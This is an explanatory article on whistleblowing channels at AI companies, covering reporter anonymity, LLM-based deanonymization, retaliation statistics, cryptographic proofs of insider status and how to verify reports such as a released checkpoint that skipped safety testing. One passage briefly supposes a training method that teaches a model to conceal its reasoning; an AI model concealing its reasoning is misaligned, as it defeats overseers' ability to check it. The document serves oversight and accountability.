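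Destroying the original report soon after analysis would also cause problems. A dispute about a model may last for months, and SB 53 requires monthly updates. The outside body could instead store the reporter's contact details separately from her report and delete them when the case closes. Before she gives her name, the body should tell her when it might have to disclose her identity. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that serving as a witness can reveal who made a report, and that government agencies generally discuss this risk with the person first. An AI company should also discuss this risk with a reporter before she serves as a witness.

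The FAA's immunity rule mainly helps people who report their own mistakes. An engineer who accidentally loaded the wrong version may be the best witness to what happened, so a company could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest error they report within ten days. The promise would exclude deliberate falsification. It would do little for an employee who reports her manager's decision, because she fears retaliation from him, not a penalty for her own error. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, also advises that confidential reporting is the wrong system for anyone who wants somebody punished.

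Whether a report should be anonymous or confidential depends partly on the claim. An anonymous mailbox is probably enough for the report about the wrong version, because the company's records can settle it. If an employee says that an executive ignored a warning in a meeting, the recipient will need to question the employee, so a confidential report is much more useful. A channel should offer both options. People who are unsure should be able to start anonymously and give their names later, because they can't become anonymous again once the recipient knows who they are.

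### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells anonymous users of its Integrity Line that the company has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Metadata is information about a message, such as when it arrived and the network address it came from. OpenAI sends any follow-up questions through the line, and the reporter may refuse to meet an investigator.

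This promise covers only what OpenAI can get from the hotline and does not specify what the supplier records. OpenAI's network may also show that an employee's work laptop opened the reporting page twenty minutes before a report arrived, so a careful employee would use her own device and internet connection.

An Anthropic employee has publicly explained an early version of the company's anonymous reporting channel. People could open its link on personal devices, even after leaving the company, and use a random password to return to read and send messages. The employee conceded that if only one person could have written a report, Anthropic could do little beyond its strong commitments against retaliation.

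A report's content can identify its author even when the metadata is withheld, for example if it includes a remark that only three people could have made. The consent rule in OpenAI's EU appendix covers such content because it extends to information from which a reporter's identity "may be directly or indirectly deduced". OpenAI should make the same promise to staff in San Francisco.

The rule limits what the people handling a report may tell others, but it does not forbid them to work out who wrote it. OpenAI says it will respect a request for anonymity, but it does not explicitly forbid managers to look for the reporter. Such a ban would make a deliberate search for the reporter a disciplinary offence, though a colleague could still recognise her story.

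### Counting the people who could have written a report

Suppose the company in the invented case has 3,000 staff, and 40 of them knew the test result. Twelve of those 40 belong to one evaluation team, and three of the twelve attended the meeting where somebody mentioned that the test had used an earlier version. We can measure the reporter's anonymity in bits. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of candidates. If N people are equally likely to have written the report, identifying the author takes log₂ N bits.

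| What the recipient can tell about the author | People who fit | Bits needed to identify her |
|---|---|---|
| She works at the company | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| She knew the test result | 40 | 5.3 |
| She belongs to the evaluation team | 12 | 3.6 |
| She was in the meeting | 3 | 1.6 |

Showing that she knew the result gives away more than half of the original 11.6 bits. A small detail can matter just as much once few candidates remain. If a quarter of the evaluation team use British spelling and she does too, the recipient gains two bits, enough to reduce twelve candidates to three. Bits from different details add up only if the details are independent. Most people who knew the result may also have known which version the team tested, so mentioning both would narrow the group only a little more than mentioning the result alone.

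The table also assumes that every candidate is equally likely. If a manager remembers that one of the three complained about the version, he may think there is an 80% chance that she wrote the report and a 10% chance for each of the others. The uncertainty then falls from 1.6 bits to about 0.9. He can retaliate without being certain, and he may punish the wrong person or stop inviting all three to meetings.

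The channel's operator can protect a reporter by separating her allegation from the evidence that she is credible. If she is credible because she attended a particular meeting, intake staff need to know that she was there, but the investigator needs only the instruction "Compare the version in the test log with the version released." Intake staff can ask her how many other people know each fact, and get her consent before passing on anything that would narrow the possible reporters to fewer than, say, ten people. The investigator should then request the test records for several models as part of a routine audit. If he begins by asking who attended the meeting, everybody there will know that the reporter was probably someone at the meeting.

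These precautions can help even if only one person could have written the message, because the evaluation team may never learn that a message started the audit. They work less well in an emergency, when there is no time to arrange an audit that looks routine.

### Access logs, marked copies and writing style

If 40 people knew a test result but only two opened the test log that week, access records can narrow the search for the reporter to those two. The channel's operator can't erase those records, but it can tell employees not to reopen a file just to take a screenshot. It can also ask the company to require a director's approval before anyone searches access logs in connection with a report, and to keep a record of each search.

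An attachment may identify its sender even if her name appears nowhere on it. A company can give each employee a slightly different copy of a document, for example by putting either one or two spaces after each sentence. Twelve such choices produce 4,096 versions, enough to give each of 3,000 employees a unique copy. Small changes in wording are harder to remove because they survive retyping. The operator should never forward the reporter's copy. It can describe the relevant facts in its own words, and the investigator can get a fresh copy from the company's systems.

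Writing style is harder to hide, and software was fairly good at recognising it even before modern language models. *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan et al., 2012) tested classifiers on blog posts by 100,000 authors. They correctly identified the author of an unlabelled text about 20% of the time, while a random guess would be right once in 100,000.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could find profiles belonging to the same person across two collections of online profiles. One experiment linked accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. A second matched users across film discussion groups on Reddit, and a third matched the earlier and later parts of individual Reddit users' histories. The models extracted clues about each person, searched for similar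 profiles, and then compared the best candidates. In the most successful experiment, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of their matches were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at the same accuracy.

An employer's chance of identifying a reporter could be higher or lower than that 68%. The models had much more text than one short report, and they used what people had written about, such as their jobs and interests, as well as how they wrote. An employer would have less text to identify but far fewer candidates, and perhaps years of messages from each.

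Operators can make this kind of search harder by asking short, specific questions instead of requesting an essay, and by letting only one or two people read the original answers. Everyone else should see a summary that the intake staff wrote. An employee might also ask a chatbot to rewrite her report in a neutral style, but if she uses her company's own model on a work account, her employer may have a copy of the first draft.

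### What the retaliation figures measure

The two figures that AIWI cites about internal reporting, 75% of successful SEC cases and 95% of retaliation cases, come from different sources.

The first figure comes from the SEC's annual report for 2021 and describes a narrower group, according to a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis. About 60% of award recipients were current or former insiders, and more than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or knew that the company was already aware of the violations. That group is roughly 45% of all recipients, and some of them may never have reported anything internally. The report's figure also covers only one year. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, puts the historical share at 80% or more.

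AIWI attributes the 95% to retaliation cases "documented by the SEC". The figure almost certainly comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues. The paper covers decisions published from 2010 to 2018 in lawsuits under two federal financial whistleblower laws. In 19 cases, a decision on the merits found illegal retaliation. Eighteen of the 19 employees (95%) had reported only internally, and the other had reported both internally and externally. In a larger set of 102 cases, which included claims that had not succeeded, 91% had reported only internally, 5% only to the government and 4% to both.

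Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation, but their data can't show this without a count of everyone who reported. Suppose 9,500 employees report internally, 500 report to the government, and companies retaliate against 2% of each group. Then 190 of the 200 victims, or 95%, reported internally, even though both groups faced the same risk.

The external route could even be more dangerous. If 9,900 people reported internally and 1% suffered retaliation, while 100 reported externally and 5% did, about 95% of the victims (99 of 104) would again be internal reporters. But the external reporters would have faced five times the risk.

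Internal reporting may still be riskier, since it tells the employer that somebody has complained, while a regulator may be able to keep a report secret. To measure the difference, researchers would need to follow people who report internally and people who report to a regulator, count how many in each group suffer retaliation, and allow for differences in what they reported. Published court decisions leave out everyone who settled or never sued. Kohn and his coauthors also work at a whistleblower law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which published *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024). They used the figures to argue for stronger legal protection, though that doesn't make their counts wrong.

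Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Year in Review* (2014) cites an Ethics Resource Center survey, which found that 21% of employees who reported workplace misconduct experienced some form of retaliation. This rate relies on employees' own accounts, covers many kinds of workplace and is more than a decade old. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for AI labs.

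### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Any figure for retaliation against reporters would depend on which dismissals are counted. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems. He and the company agree that it accused him of leaking information, but they disagree about whether his earlier warnings about security contributed to the dismissal.

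In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with colleagues. By his account, he sent the memo to some board members after a serious security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said the leak was a document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, which he described as normal practice at the time. He also said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than giving him another warning.

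An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security, and said OpenAI had dealt with a 2023 security incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Both accounts could be partly true. Sharing the document may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced against anyone, or OpenAI may have punished him more severely because he had gone to the board. Outsiders don't have notes from the dismissal meeting or evidence of how the company treated other employees who had shared similar documents, both of which would help settle the question.

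An anonymous hotline would probably not have protected him. His colleagues had already read the memo under his name, so they would have recognised an unsigned copy sent to the board.

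## Showing that an anonymous reporter is an insider

When a director receives an unsigned message, proof that the sender works at the lab would help rule out a competitor. The oldest way to provide this proof is to have someone both sides trust check the reporter's identity and keep it secret. Cryptographers have since developed methods that don't need this person, or that at least reveal less to them.

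### Lawyers who vouch for anonymous tips

The SEC, the US securities regulator, pays awards for tips that lead to penalties of more than $1 million. People can send a tip anonymously, but SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024) warns that they need a lawyer to be eligible for an award. SEC's *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) sets out the lawyer's part. The client completes the tip form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, who submits the information without the client's name. The lawyer must certify four things:

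- she has verified the client's identity;
- she has reviewed the signed form and, as far as she knows, it is true and complete;
- the client has irrevocably agreed that the SEC may have the signed form if it is concerned that he knowingly lied or used a false document;
- she will hand over the form within seven days if the SEC asks for it on that ground.

The SEC's condition for learning a tipster's name is much narrower than the one the printer Benjamin Russell set for his authors in Boston, and only the SEC gets the name. The arrangement also partly answers Justice Scalia's complaint that nobody can hold an anonymous author to account, because a tipster who lies has already signed a statement that could be used to convict him. But the SEC decides when it is concerned, so an honest tipster with a surprising story depends on its restraint in asking for names. He must also give the SEC his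 name before it will pay him.

According to National Law Review, the lawyer confirms the client's identity by looking at a current government document such as a passport or driving licence. This doesn't show where the client works, but it is enough for the SEC, which also rewards outsiders. A channel for AI staff could copy the procedure and have the lawyer certify that she has seen a recent payslip or, for a contractor, a contract. She could also certify something more specific, such as that her client belongs to the evaluation team.

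A lawyer's assurance that the information on the form is true will usually be less reliable, because few lawyers can read a test log. Her file also names the client. Legal privilege protects it from most demands for disclosure, but not from theft or careless handling.

### Checking the signatures on open letters

The organisers of an open letter may have to verify that hundreds of signatories are insiders within a few days. In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous and all from verified current employees. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et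 OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* later reported almost a thousand. Signatories had to prove that they held a google.com or openai.com email address.

Clubic also describes some of the signatories as former employees. People normally lose their work email address when they leave, so either the organisers had another way to verify former staff or one of the two accounts is imprecise.

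Organisers usually check a work email address by sending it a link and seeing whether anyone clicks. This is quick, and it keeps out people who have no account at the company. However, the email passes through the company's mail system, which can record everyone who received one, so a signatory who is anonymous to the public may be easy for her employer to identify. If she instead sends the organisers a photograph of her payslip from a personal phone, her employer learns nothing, but the organisers learn more about her than they need.

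"Verified" can also mean that someone's signature, rather than her employment, has been confirmed. The Future of Life Institute puts every published signature on its open letters through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a human review. It reserves "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have publicly declared that they signed. These checks are good evidence that a named person signed, but they don't show where she works unless she used a work address, and an anonymous signatory can't make a public declaration.

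A larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. An earlier copy of the list, saved on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. An anonymous entry shows only an employer, as in "Anonymous — Meta". If the organisers had invented a named signatory, a colleague would probably have noticed, but nobody outside the organising team can check an anonymous entry.

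One OpenAI employee appears on the list as "Roon", his name on social media. In a post quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he said he had signed with his real name but the organisers preferred the pseudonym. So the organisers knew who he was, although most readers knew him only by reputation.

An anonymous entry protects someone better when the company listed next to it is larger. thezvi also quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that 546 (9.8%) of the 5,567 people who listed Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn had signed. The share was 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. An anonymous signatory from Anthropic is therefore one of about 5,000 people, even after a reader rules out everyone who signed by name. At a start-up with twenty staff, the same entry would offer very little protection.

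Proof of employment also goes out of date. The July list gives Jacob Coxon's employer as Anthropic and Jasmine Wang's as OpenAI, but both had left by early October. A channel should record the date of each check, because a reporter who worked at a lab when checked may have left since.

### Blind-signed tokens

Lawyers and organisers have to know the reporter's name to vouch for her. In 1982 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign something without seeing it. He compared it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, and the signature transfers to a slip inside that only the employee takes out.

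A digital signature uses two keys. The issuer signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In RSA, a widely used system, the keys consist of numbers, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a public number n. Suppose n is 33, the rest of the public key is e = 3, and the private key is d = 7. The employee wants a signature on the token number 5.

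1. She picks a secret blinding factor, 2. She cubes it and multiplies the result by her token number: 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. She sends the 7 to the issuer under her own name.
2. The issuer confirms that she is on the staff and signs by raising 7 to the power of 7. The result is 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28. It sends her the 28 and records that she has had her token.
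3. She divides 28 by her blinding factor and gets 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5, a number the issuer has never seen.
4. Months later, she sends the channel an anonymous report with the numbers 5 and 14. The recipient cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. That matches her token number, so he accepts the signature.

The blinding factor can be removed because each key reverses the other's operation. For a message m and a blinding factor r, the issuer computes (m × rᵉ)ᵈ. This equals mᵈ × r, because raising r to the power e and then to the power d gives r again. Dividing by r leaves mᵈ, the ordinary signature on m.

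The issuer's records show that this employee sent 7 and received 28. But a colleague who chose token number 13 and blinding factor 4 would also have sent 7. Every usable token number gives 7 with some blinding factor, so the issuer can't use its records to connect her to token number 5.

With numbers this small, anyone could forge a token, because 33 is 3 × 11 and a forger who knows that can work out the private key in a minute or so. Real systems use an n of at least 617 digits, which nobody knows how to factor with today's computers. Even with a large n, a forger could start from a signature, say 2, cube it, and claim that 2 is the issuer's signature on 8, which would pass the check. To prevent this, real systems sign a hash of the token, a scrambled number that anyone can compute from the token. The forger would then need a token whose hash is 8, and there is no practical way to find one.

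The issuer's list of who collected a token can still help identify the reporter. If four employees ask for tokens in March and a report arrives in April, the company has four suspects. Issuing tokens to all 3,000 staff automatically, perhaps every quarter, avoids this because having a token no longer singles anyone out. The issuer also has to use the same key for everyone. If it secretly signed one suspect's token with a special key, it would recognise that token when it came back. Publishing the key where all staff can check their tokens against it prevents this.

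Tokens also have weaknesses that the mathematics cannot fix. An employee can give her token to a friend or sell it to a competitor. A company that ran the system itself could issue unlimited tokens and use them to fake insider reports praising its safety tests. An outside body should therefore issue the tokens, using a staff list from the company. If employees generate their tokens on work laptops, monitoring software may copy the number before they blind it.

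### Ring signatures

*How to Leak a Secret* (2001), by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman, removes the need for the issuer's signature. Its example is a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist something embarrassing about the prime minister and prove that the story comes from somebody in the cabinet. The paper's solution, the ring signature, requires only that each member of the group has a public key that others can look up.

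Suppose the employee in the invented case wants to show that she is one of the twelve people on the evaluation team.

1. She collects her eleven colleagues' public keys and adds her own.
2. She hashes her message. The result fixes a calculation that runs around a ring of twelve places, starting from a number she picks at random. Each place adds its own value to the mix, and after the twelfth the calculation must arrive back at the starting number.
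3. For each colleague's place she picks a random number and applies that colleague's public key to it. Anyone can do this.
4. Only one value in her own place will now close the ring. She uses her private key to find the number that produces it, which is not feasible without a private key belonging to one of the twelve.
5. She sends the message with the twelve public keys, the starting number and the twelve numbers.

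The recipient applies each public key to its number and checks that the ring closes. If it does, somebody in the group signed this exact message, since any change to the text would change the calculation. The number the signer calculated with her private key looks as random as the eleven she picked.

Her colleagues don't have to agree to this or know about it, which makes the method hard for a company to block. But it also makes eleven people suspects without their consent, and an innocent member has no good way to prove that she did not sign. A reporter can reduce the suspicion on each person by including the whole staff, but then she proves only that she works at the company.

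The recipient still needs a reliable list of whose key is whose. Many software engineers have public keys on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but anyone can open an account there and claim to work at OpenAI. A company directory of staff keys would be better evidence, as long as there is no record of who reads it. Whoever compiles the directory could secretly add a key of their own, so the list needs the same outside control as a token issuer.

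The reporter can also limit what happens if her message leaks. If she adds the director's public key to the ring, he can conclude that an employee wrote the message, because he knows that he didn't. Anyone else who sees it has to consider that he might have forged it, so the signature is much less useful to them.

### Linkable signatures

An ordinary ring signature doesn't show whether five messages came from five employees or from one employee who wrote five times. An independent organisation would need to know this before it could make the kind of public announcement Saunders hoped for.

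Linkable ring signatures, which cryptographers developed a few years after the original paper, include a tag calculated from the signer's private key. The same key always produces the same tag, so the recipient can tell that two messages share an author without learning who she is. The cryptocurrency Monero uses such tags to stop people from spending the same coin twice. In a reporting channel, the tag would give the author a lasting pseudonym like "Cedar", but she would need a second key to get another.

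Like any lasting pseudonym, a tag makes its author easier to identify with each new message. Unlike a plain ring signature, it also puts her at permanent risk, because anyone who later obtains her private key can recalculate the tag and confirm that she was the author. A company that issued the key may have kept a copy.

A sensible compromise is to calculate the tag from the private key and a case number. All of one person's messages about a case then share a tag, so the recipient can link them and count how many people have reported on it, but nobody can connect the employee's report about a test to one she sends next year about something else.

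### Proofs based on a company login

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A reporter could use one to prove the statement "I have a company account". The method uses existing signatures, so the company doesn't have to cooperate.

When an employee uses a Google work account to sign in to another website, Google sends a short signed statement that includes her email address and her company's domain. If she showed this statement to a director, it would prove her employment and reveal her name. StealthNote, an open-source message board for anonymous posts by colleagues, gets round this in four steps:

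1. Her browser creates a temporary pair of keys, scrambles the public one with some random data, and includes the result in the login request.
2. Google's signed statement comes back with that scrambled value inside it.
3. Her browser computes a proof that she holds a statement with a valid Google signature, that it names this company's domain, and that it contains the scrambled form of this temporary key. The proof leaves out her address.
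4. She signs her message with the temporary key. Readers check the proof against Google's public key and the message against the temporary one.

An email can serve the same purpose as the login, because most companies' mail servers sign outgoing messages. Those signatures can also help check whether a leaked email is authentic.

StealthNote's weaknesses are mostly outside the proof itself. Google knows that the reporter signed in to StealthNote, and administrators of a company's Google accounts can generally see which outside services staff have connected to. If only one employee signed in that month and one message appeared, the administrators can work out who wrote it. They can also create an account for a person who doesn't exist. The reporter also has to trust the website, because it supplies the program that handles her login, and a malicious version could send her address elsewhere.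 A mistake in that program could also let an outsider produce a proof that looks valid.

A domain also identifies a group only broadly. A proof for google.com covers well over 100,000 people, very few of whom have had anything to do with a dangerous-capability test, and probably covers any contractor with a company address.

Counting reporters is difficult here as well. The site could stop one person from posing as several by calculating a tag from each person's account number. But Google knows all the account numbers, so it could calculate every tag and identify the reporter unless the calculation also included a secret that Google doesn't have.

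### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Who issues the credential | Who could be the author | What the records show | Former staff | Follow-up messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Employer, through a payslip the lawyer checks | Whatever group the lawyer names | The lawyer's file has her name | Yes, with old documents | Linked through the lawyer |
| Email check by organisers | Employer, through a work address | Everyone with an address there | The mail system logs the confirmation message | Only with another check | Linked if organisers keep the list |
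| Blind-signed token | Outside body with a staff list | Everyone who received a token | Who received one, but not which | Yes, until the issuer retires the key | Separate, unless one token opens a mailbox |
| Ring signature | Nobody, but someone must list the keys | The group she picks | Possibly who looked up the keys | While their keys stay on the list | Separate, or linked by a tag |
| Login proof | Google or another login provider | Everyone with an account on the domain | That she signed in to the service | No, once the account closes | Linked while she keeps the same temporary key |

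Those who run the channel must decide whether former staff qualify, and there is a good case for including them. The "Right to Warn" letter had more former than current employees among its named signatories, and someone who has just left may know as much as her old colleagues and have less to lose. A token issuer can use a new key each quarter, so that a token shows when its holder was on the staff. If a report concerns a test run in March, the recipient can then confirm that the reporter was on the staff that quarter without needing to know whether she still is.

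Blind-signed tokens, issued by an outside body to all staff and contractors, look like the best general method for a company setting up a channel now. The reporter's name is never attached to her report, and the token shows only that she is one of the many people who received one. But the company has to set the system up before anyone needs it. An employee who finds the wrong version number tonight, at a company without such a system, will do better with a lawyer. The lawyer can also advise her on whether the screenshot is safe to send, which she can't learn from any proof that she is an insider.

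### Membership and truth

Almost the only thing to verify in an open letter is whether its signatures really come from insiders. *Pacing the Frontier* expressed a judgement and asked for a policy, and it was newsworthy because so many people at the companies agreed with it.

The message about the wrong model version is testimony, so proving that its author works at the company does much less to establish that it is true. Suppose a director has received 100 unsigned accusations over the years, 50 from outsiders and 50 from staff, and that 5 of the outsiders and 20 of the staff were right. These invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. If he knows nothing about the author of a new message, it has a 25% chance of being right. Proof that she works at the company raises that to 40%, which is a real improvement, but the message is still more likely to be wrong than right.

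A proof that she belongs to the evaluation team would probably raise it further, but would also reduce the number of possible authors from 3,000 to twelve. Even then, her signature shows only that nobody altered the message after she signed it. The director still has to get the test log to check whether the message was accurate.

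## Checking whether a report is true

Checking a report mostly means comparing records. An investigator splits the report into claims, secures the relevant records, compares those records, and asks the reporter about anything still unclear. The investigator interviews the people involved last, once the records are safe.

### Splitting the message into claims

During training, a company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Suppose the employee reports that the team tested checkpoint 41 but the company released checkpoint 44. Her complaint rests on five claims, which the investigator can check separately.

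| Claim | Where to look | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The team ran the published test on checkpoint 41 | The test log, and the computing cluster's own record of the job | The job loaded checkpoint 44 under an old label |
| The company released checkpoint 44 | The release record | The company released 41 after all |
| Further training changed the model in between | The training system's job history | Engineers only repackaged 41 |
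| Nobody tested 44 before the release | Every test job on the cluster up to the release date | A second test, perhaps by another team |
| The safety framework promised a test of the final version | The framework in force on the release date | Wording that allows a test of an earlier version |

The employee's complaint depends on nobody having tested checkpoint 44, although she never wrote that. A complete list of the cluster's jobs should show whether anyone did, because a dangerous-capability test on a large model uses a lot of computing time. An empty results folder isn't enough to prove that there was no test, because somebody may have saved a later result elsewhere.

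The investigator also has to read the version of the framework that was in force when the model was released. Anthropic lists five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Someone checking a model released on 20 May would need the 29 April version, even though a newer one came out six days later.

Checkpoint names are weak evidence, because an engineer can rename a file or move the label "final" to another file. A hash of the whole file is better evidence. Identical files always have the same hash, and there is no known practical way to make two different files share a hash under a modern hashing method. If the test log and the release record contain the same hash, the team tested the released model and the employee is wrong about the version.

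A hash mismatch is harder to interpret, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash even if training had stopped. Comparing hashes also doesn't measure how differently two models behave. The investigator needs the training history to find out whether anyone trained the model after checkpoint 41.

### Securing records without pointing to the reporter

Companies often delete old logs automatically, so the investigator should first stop the deletion and have someone outside the evaluation team copy the records. He should also note the hash of each copy, when he received it and who has opened it, so he can later show that nobody altered it. StoneTurn, a consultancy, includes protecting evidence and keeping a clear audit trail in its outline of a whistleblowing investigation.

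The person checking the report can frame the request as a routine audit by asking for the job number, date, test name and hash of the weights for every model the company released in the past year. If a different team of twelve tested each of six models, 72 people could have prompted the request, rather than 12. The test results aren't needed for this comparison, and leaving them out avoids collecting dangerous information in one place.

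This works best if the company compares the hashes after every release. The request is then routine rather than a pretext, and the check might catch the error before anyone reports it. The protection lasts only until the company corrects the safety document, because everyone who worked on that model will then guess that somebody complained.

The investigator should make sure that the records are independent of each other. A spreadsheet that the evaluation team copied from its own log adds no evidence, and neither does a colleague who heard about the mismatch from the reporter. The cluster's job record is much better corroboration, because a different team's system produces it automatically. Someone who wanted to fake a test of checkpoint 44 would have to alter both the evaluation log and the job record.

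### Questions for the reporter

The investigator can put any remaining questions to the reporter through the channel's mailbox. He should leave the answer out of the question. "Which checkpoint did the team test?" is better than "Did the team test checkpoint 41?", because anyone can agree with a suggested answer, and an impostor would learn from it what the company already knows. In this case he might ask:

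- Did you see the log entry yourself, or did somebody tell you about it?
- Which column of the log gives the version?
- Do you know of any later test?
- Where else would you expect the same information to appear?

If she can describe the log's columns, she has probably seen it, though she may have misread it. The question about other places is often the most valuable because it can lead him to a record that doesn't depend on her. But each answer may narrow down who she could be, so he should ask only what he can't find out from the company's systems.

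Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, describes a case that went roughly as follows. Internal audit received information about an employee from a caller and began a covert investigation. The auditors went back to the caller to verify the statements as far as they could. HR then interviewed the employee, who denied the claims but had no credible alternative explanation for the events the auditors had verified. The employer dismissed the employee seven weeks after the first report. An investigator facing a release date has much less time and should start by comparing the two hashes, which might take an afternoon.

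### How much detail to ask for

Employees get conflicting advice about how much detail to include. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. This warning is in its procedure for reporting misconduct, not the one for safety concerns, but an employee who can't tell which kind of report she is making will probably apply it to both. Anthropic asks staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to give detail, but also to leave out sensitive code and protected technical details.

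Anthropic has a good reason for the exclusion. Reports can pass through an outside supplier's software, which shouldn't hold an account of how a model helped somebody with a pathogen. But checking a claim often requires technical details, and a careful employee may wonder whether even a checkpoint number is protected. If she leaves it out to be safe, her report becomes vaguer and easier to dismiss.

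Someone making a report can avoid much of this problem by pointing to a record instead of copying it, which also helps protect trade secrets. For example, "Compare the weights hash in evaluation job 2217 with the one in the release record" includes no code or test results, and an investigator with access can check it in minutes. But perhaps only a few people know the job number, so including it could help identify the person reporting. They could start with the month and the name of the system, and give the number only if the investigator can't find the job without it.

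Some concerns can't be reported just by pointing to the evidence. An employee who thinks a training method teaches the model to conceal its reasoning may have to explain the method. She can still name the place in the company's code where an authorised engineer should look, and keep the explanation short until she knows who will read it. A company that asks reporters to leave out details has a duty to ask for them later. It should never close a report as too vague without sending at least one question and giving the reporter, say, two weeks to reply.

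### What signatures, timestamps and metadata establish

In the invented case, the screenshot is one of the least useful things the employee sent, because anyone can edit a screenshot and the investigator can look at the original log. Documents matter more to people who can't see the company's systems, such as regulators and journalists. Several technical marks can help them judge whether a document is authentic.

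DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM, helps mail providers reject messages with forged senders. When an employee sends an email, the company's mail server calculates a hash of the text and certain header lines, usually including the sender, the date and the subject. It signs the hash with a private key. The receiving server checks the signature with the matching public key, which the company publishes in the internet's directory of domain names.

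These signatures also let outsiders authenticate leaked email. *KeyForge* (2019), a paper on email theft, describes how WikiLeaks published emails from the Democratic National Committee and others during a US election season. Readers could confirm that many were genuine by checking signatures from Google's mail server, although the writers had never intended to authenticate them.

A valid signature on an email shows that a server holding the company's key signed it and that the signed parts haven't changed since. It doesn't show who wrote the email, because an intruder could have used the account, or whether the contents are true. An engineer may mistakenly write that something was never tested, and a colleague may have corrected him an hour later in an email that the leaker left out. A failed check doesn't prove forgery, since forwarding can alter the text and the company may have withdrawn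 an old key.

A DKIM-signed email can identify an anonymous reporter, because the signed header lines usually include the recipient's address. If she deletes her address, the signature no longer matches. She can safely pass on a signed email only if it went to a large mailing list and she first removes the unsigned header lines that record its delivery to her.

*KeyForge* proposes signatures that let mail servers reject fakes on arrival, but that a thief can't later use to prove to others that a stolen email is real. This would protect people whose email is stolen, but it would also deprive an honest leaker of a way to prove that a document is real. *SoK* (2018), a survey of secure email, describes a related property called deniability, which lets the recipient confirm who sent a message but not prove it to a third party. The survey found almost no use of deniable signatures in email programs,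 though designers of instant messaging often consider the idea. A copy of a conversation from a deniable chat service may therefore prove nothing to someone who wasn't part of it.

Timestamps are easy to overrate. The date on an ordinary file comes from a computer's clock, which its owner can change. An outside timestamping service can sign the file's hash together with the current time, which proves that the file existed by then. This doesn't prove that the file is genuine, because a forger can have a forgery timestamped too. Honest records can also show different dates because of time zones. A test that starts at 11.30 p.m. on 3 March in California appears under 4 March in a log that uses Universal Time.

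Some cameras and image editors attach provenance metadata, a signed record of how they created or changed a file. The best-known standard is C2PA. An intact record shows which device or program signed the file and which edits were recorded. It can't show that the scene was real, because a genuine camera can photograph a fake document on a screen. Screenshots and uploads often remove the metadata, so its absence means little. Metadata that survives may reveal the reporter's device or location.

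Google also hides a watermark called SynthID in the pixels of images that its AI systems make. In January 2026, this watermark helped expose a man who claimed to be reporting fraud at a food delivery company.

### The food-delivery hoax

On 2 January a Reddit user named Trowaway_whistleblow posted what seemed to be a confession by a software engineer about to leave a large delivery app. He wrote that the company slowed ordinary orders to make priority orders look faster, and charged customers a fee that it spent on lobbying against drivers' unions. His worst allegation was that it gave each driver a "desperation score" and stopped offering well-paid orders to those who seemed most in need of work.

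Casey Newton, a technology journalist, contacted the poster and described the exchange in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the poster sent a picture of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name obscured. The next morning he sent an 18-page technical paper, dated October 2024 and marked "Confidential" on every page, which purported to come from a behavioural economics division at Uber. The paper was full of charts and formulas, and at first it fooled Newton, who admits he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

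The paper matched the Reddit post too well. Most of it described the software behind the desperation score, but it also supported every other accusation in the post, including some that had no place in a paper about software design. It even proposed listening to drivers through their phones to work out their emotional state. The source told Newton that other reporters had the paper too, and asked when he would publish. When Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could explain the paper, the source answered, "Not really."

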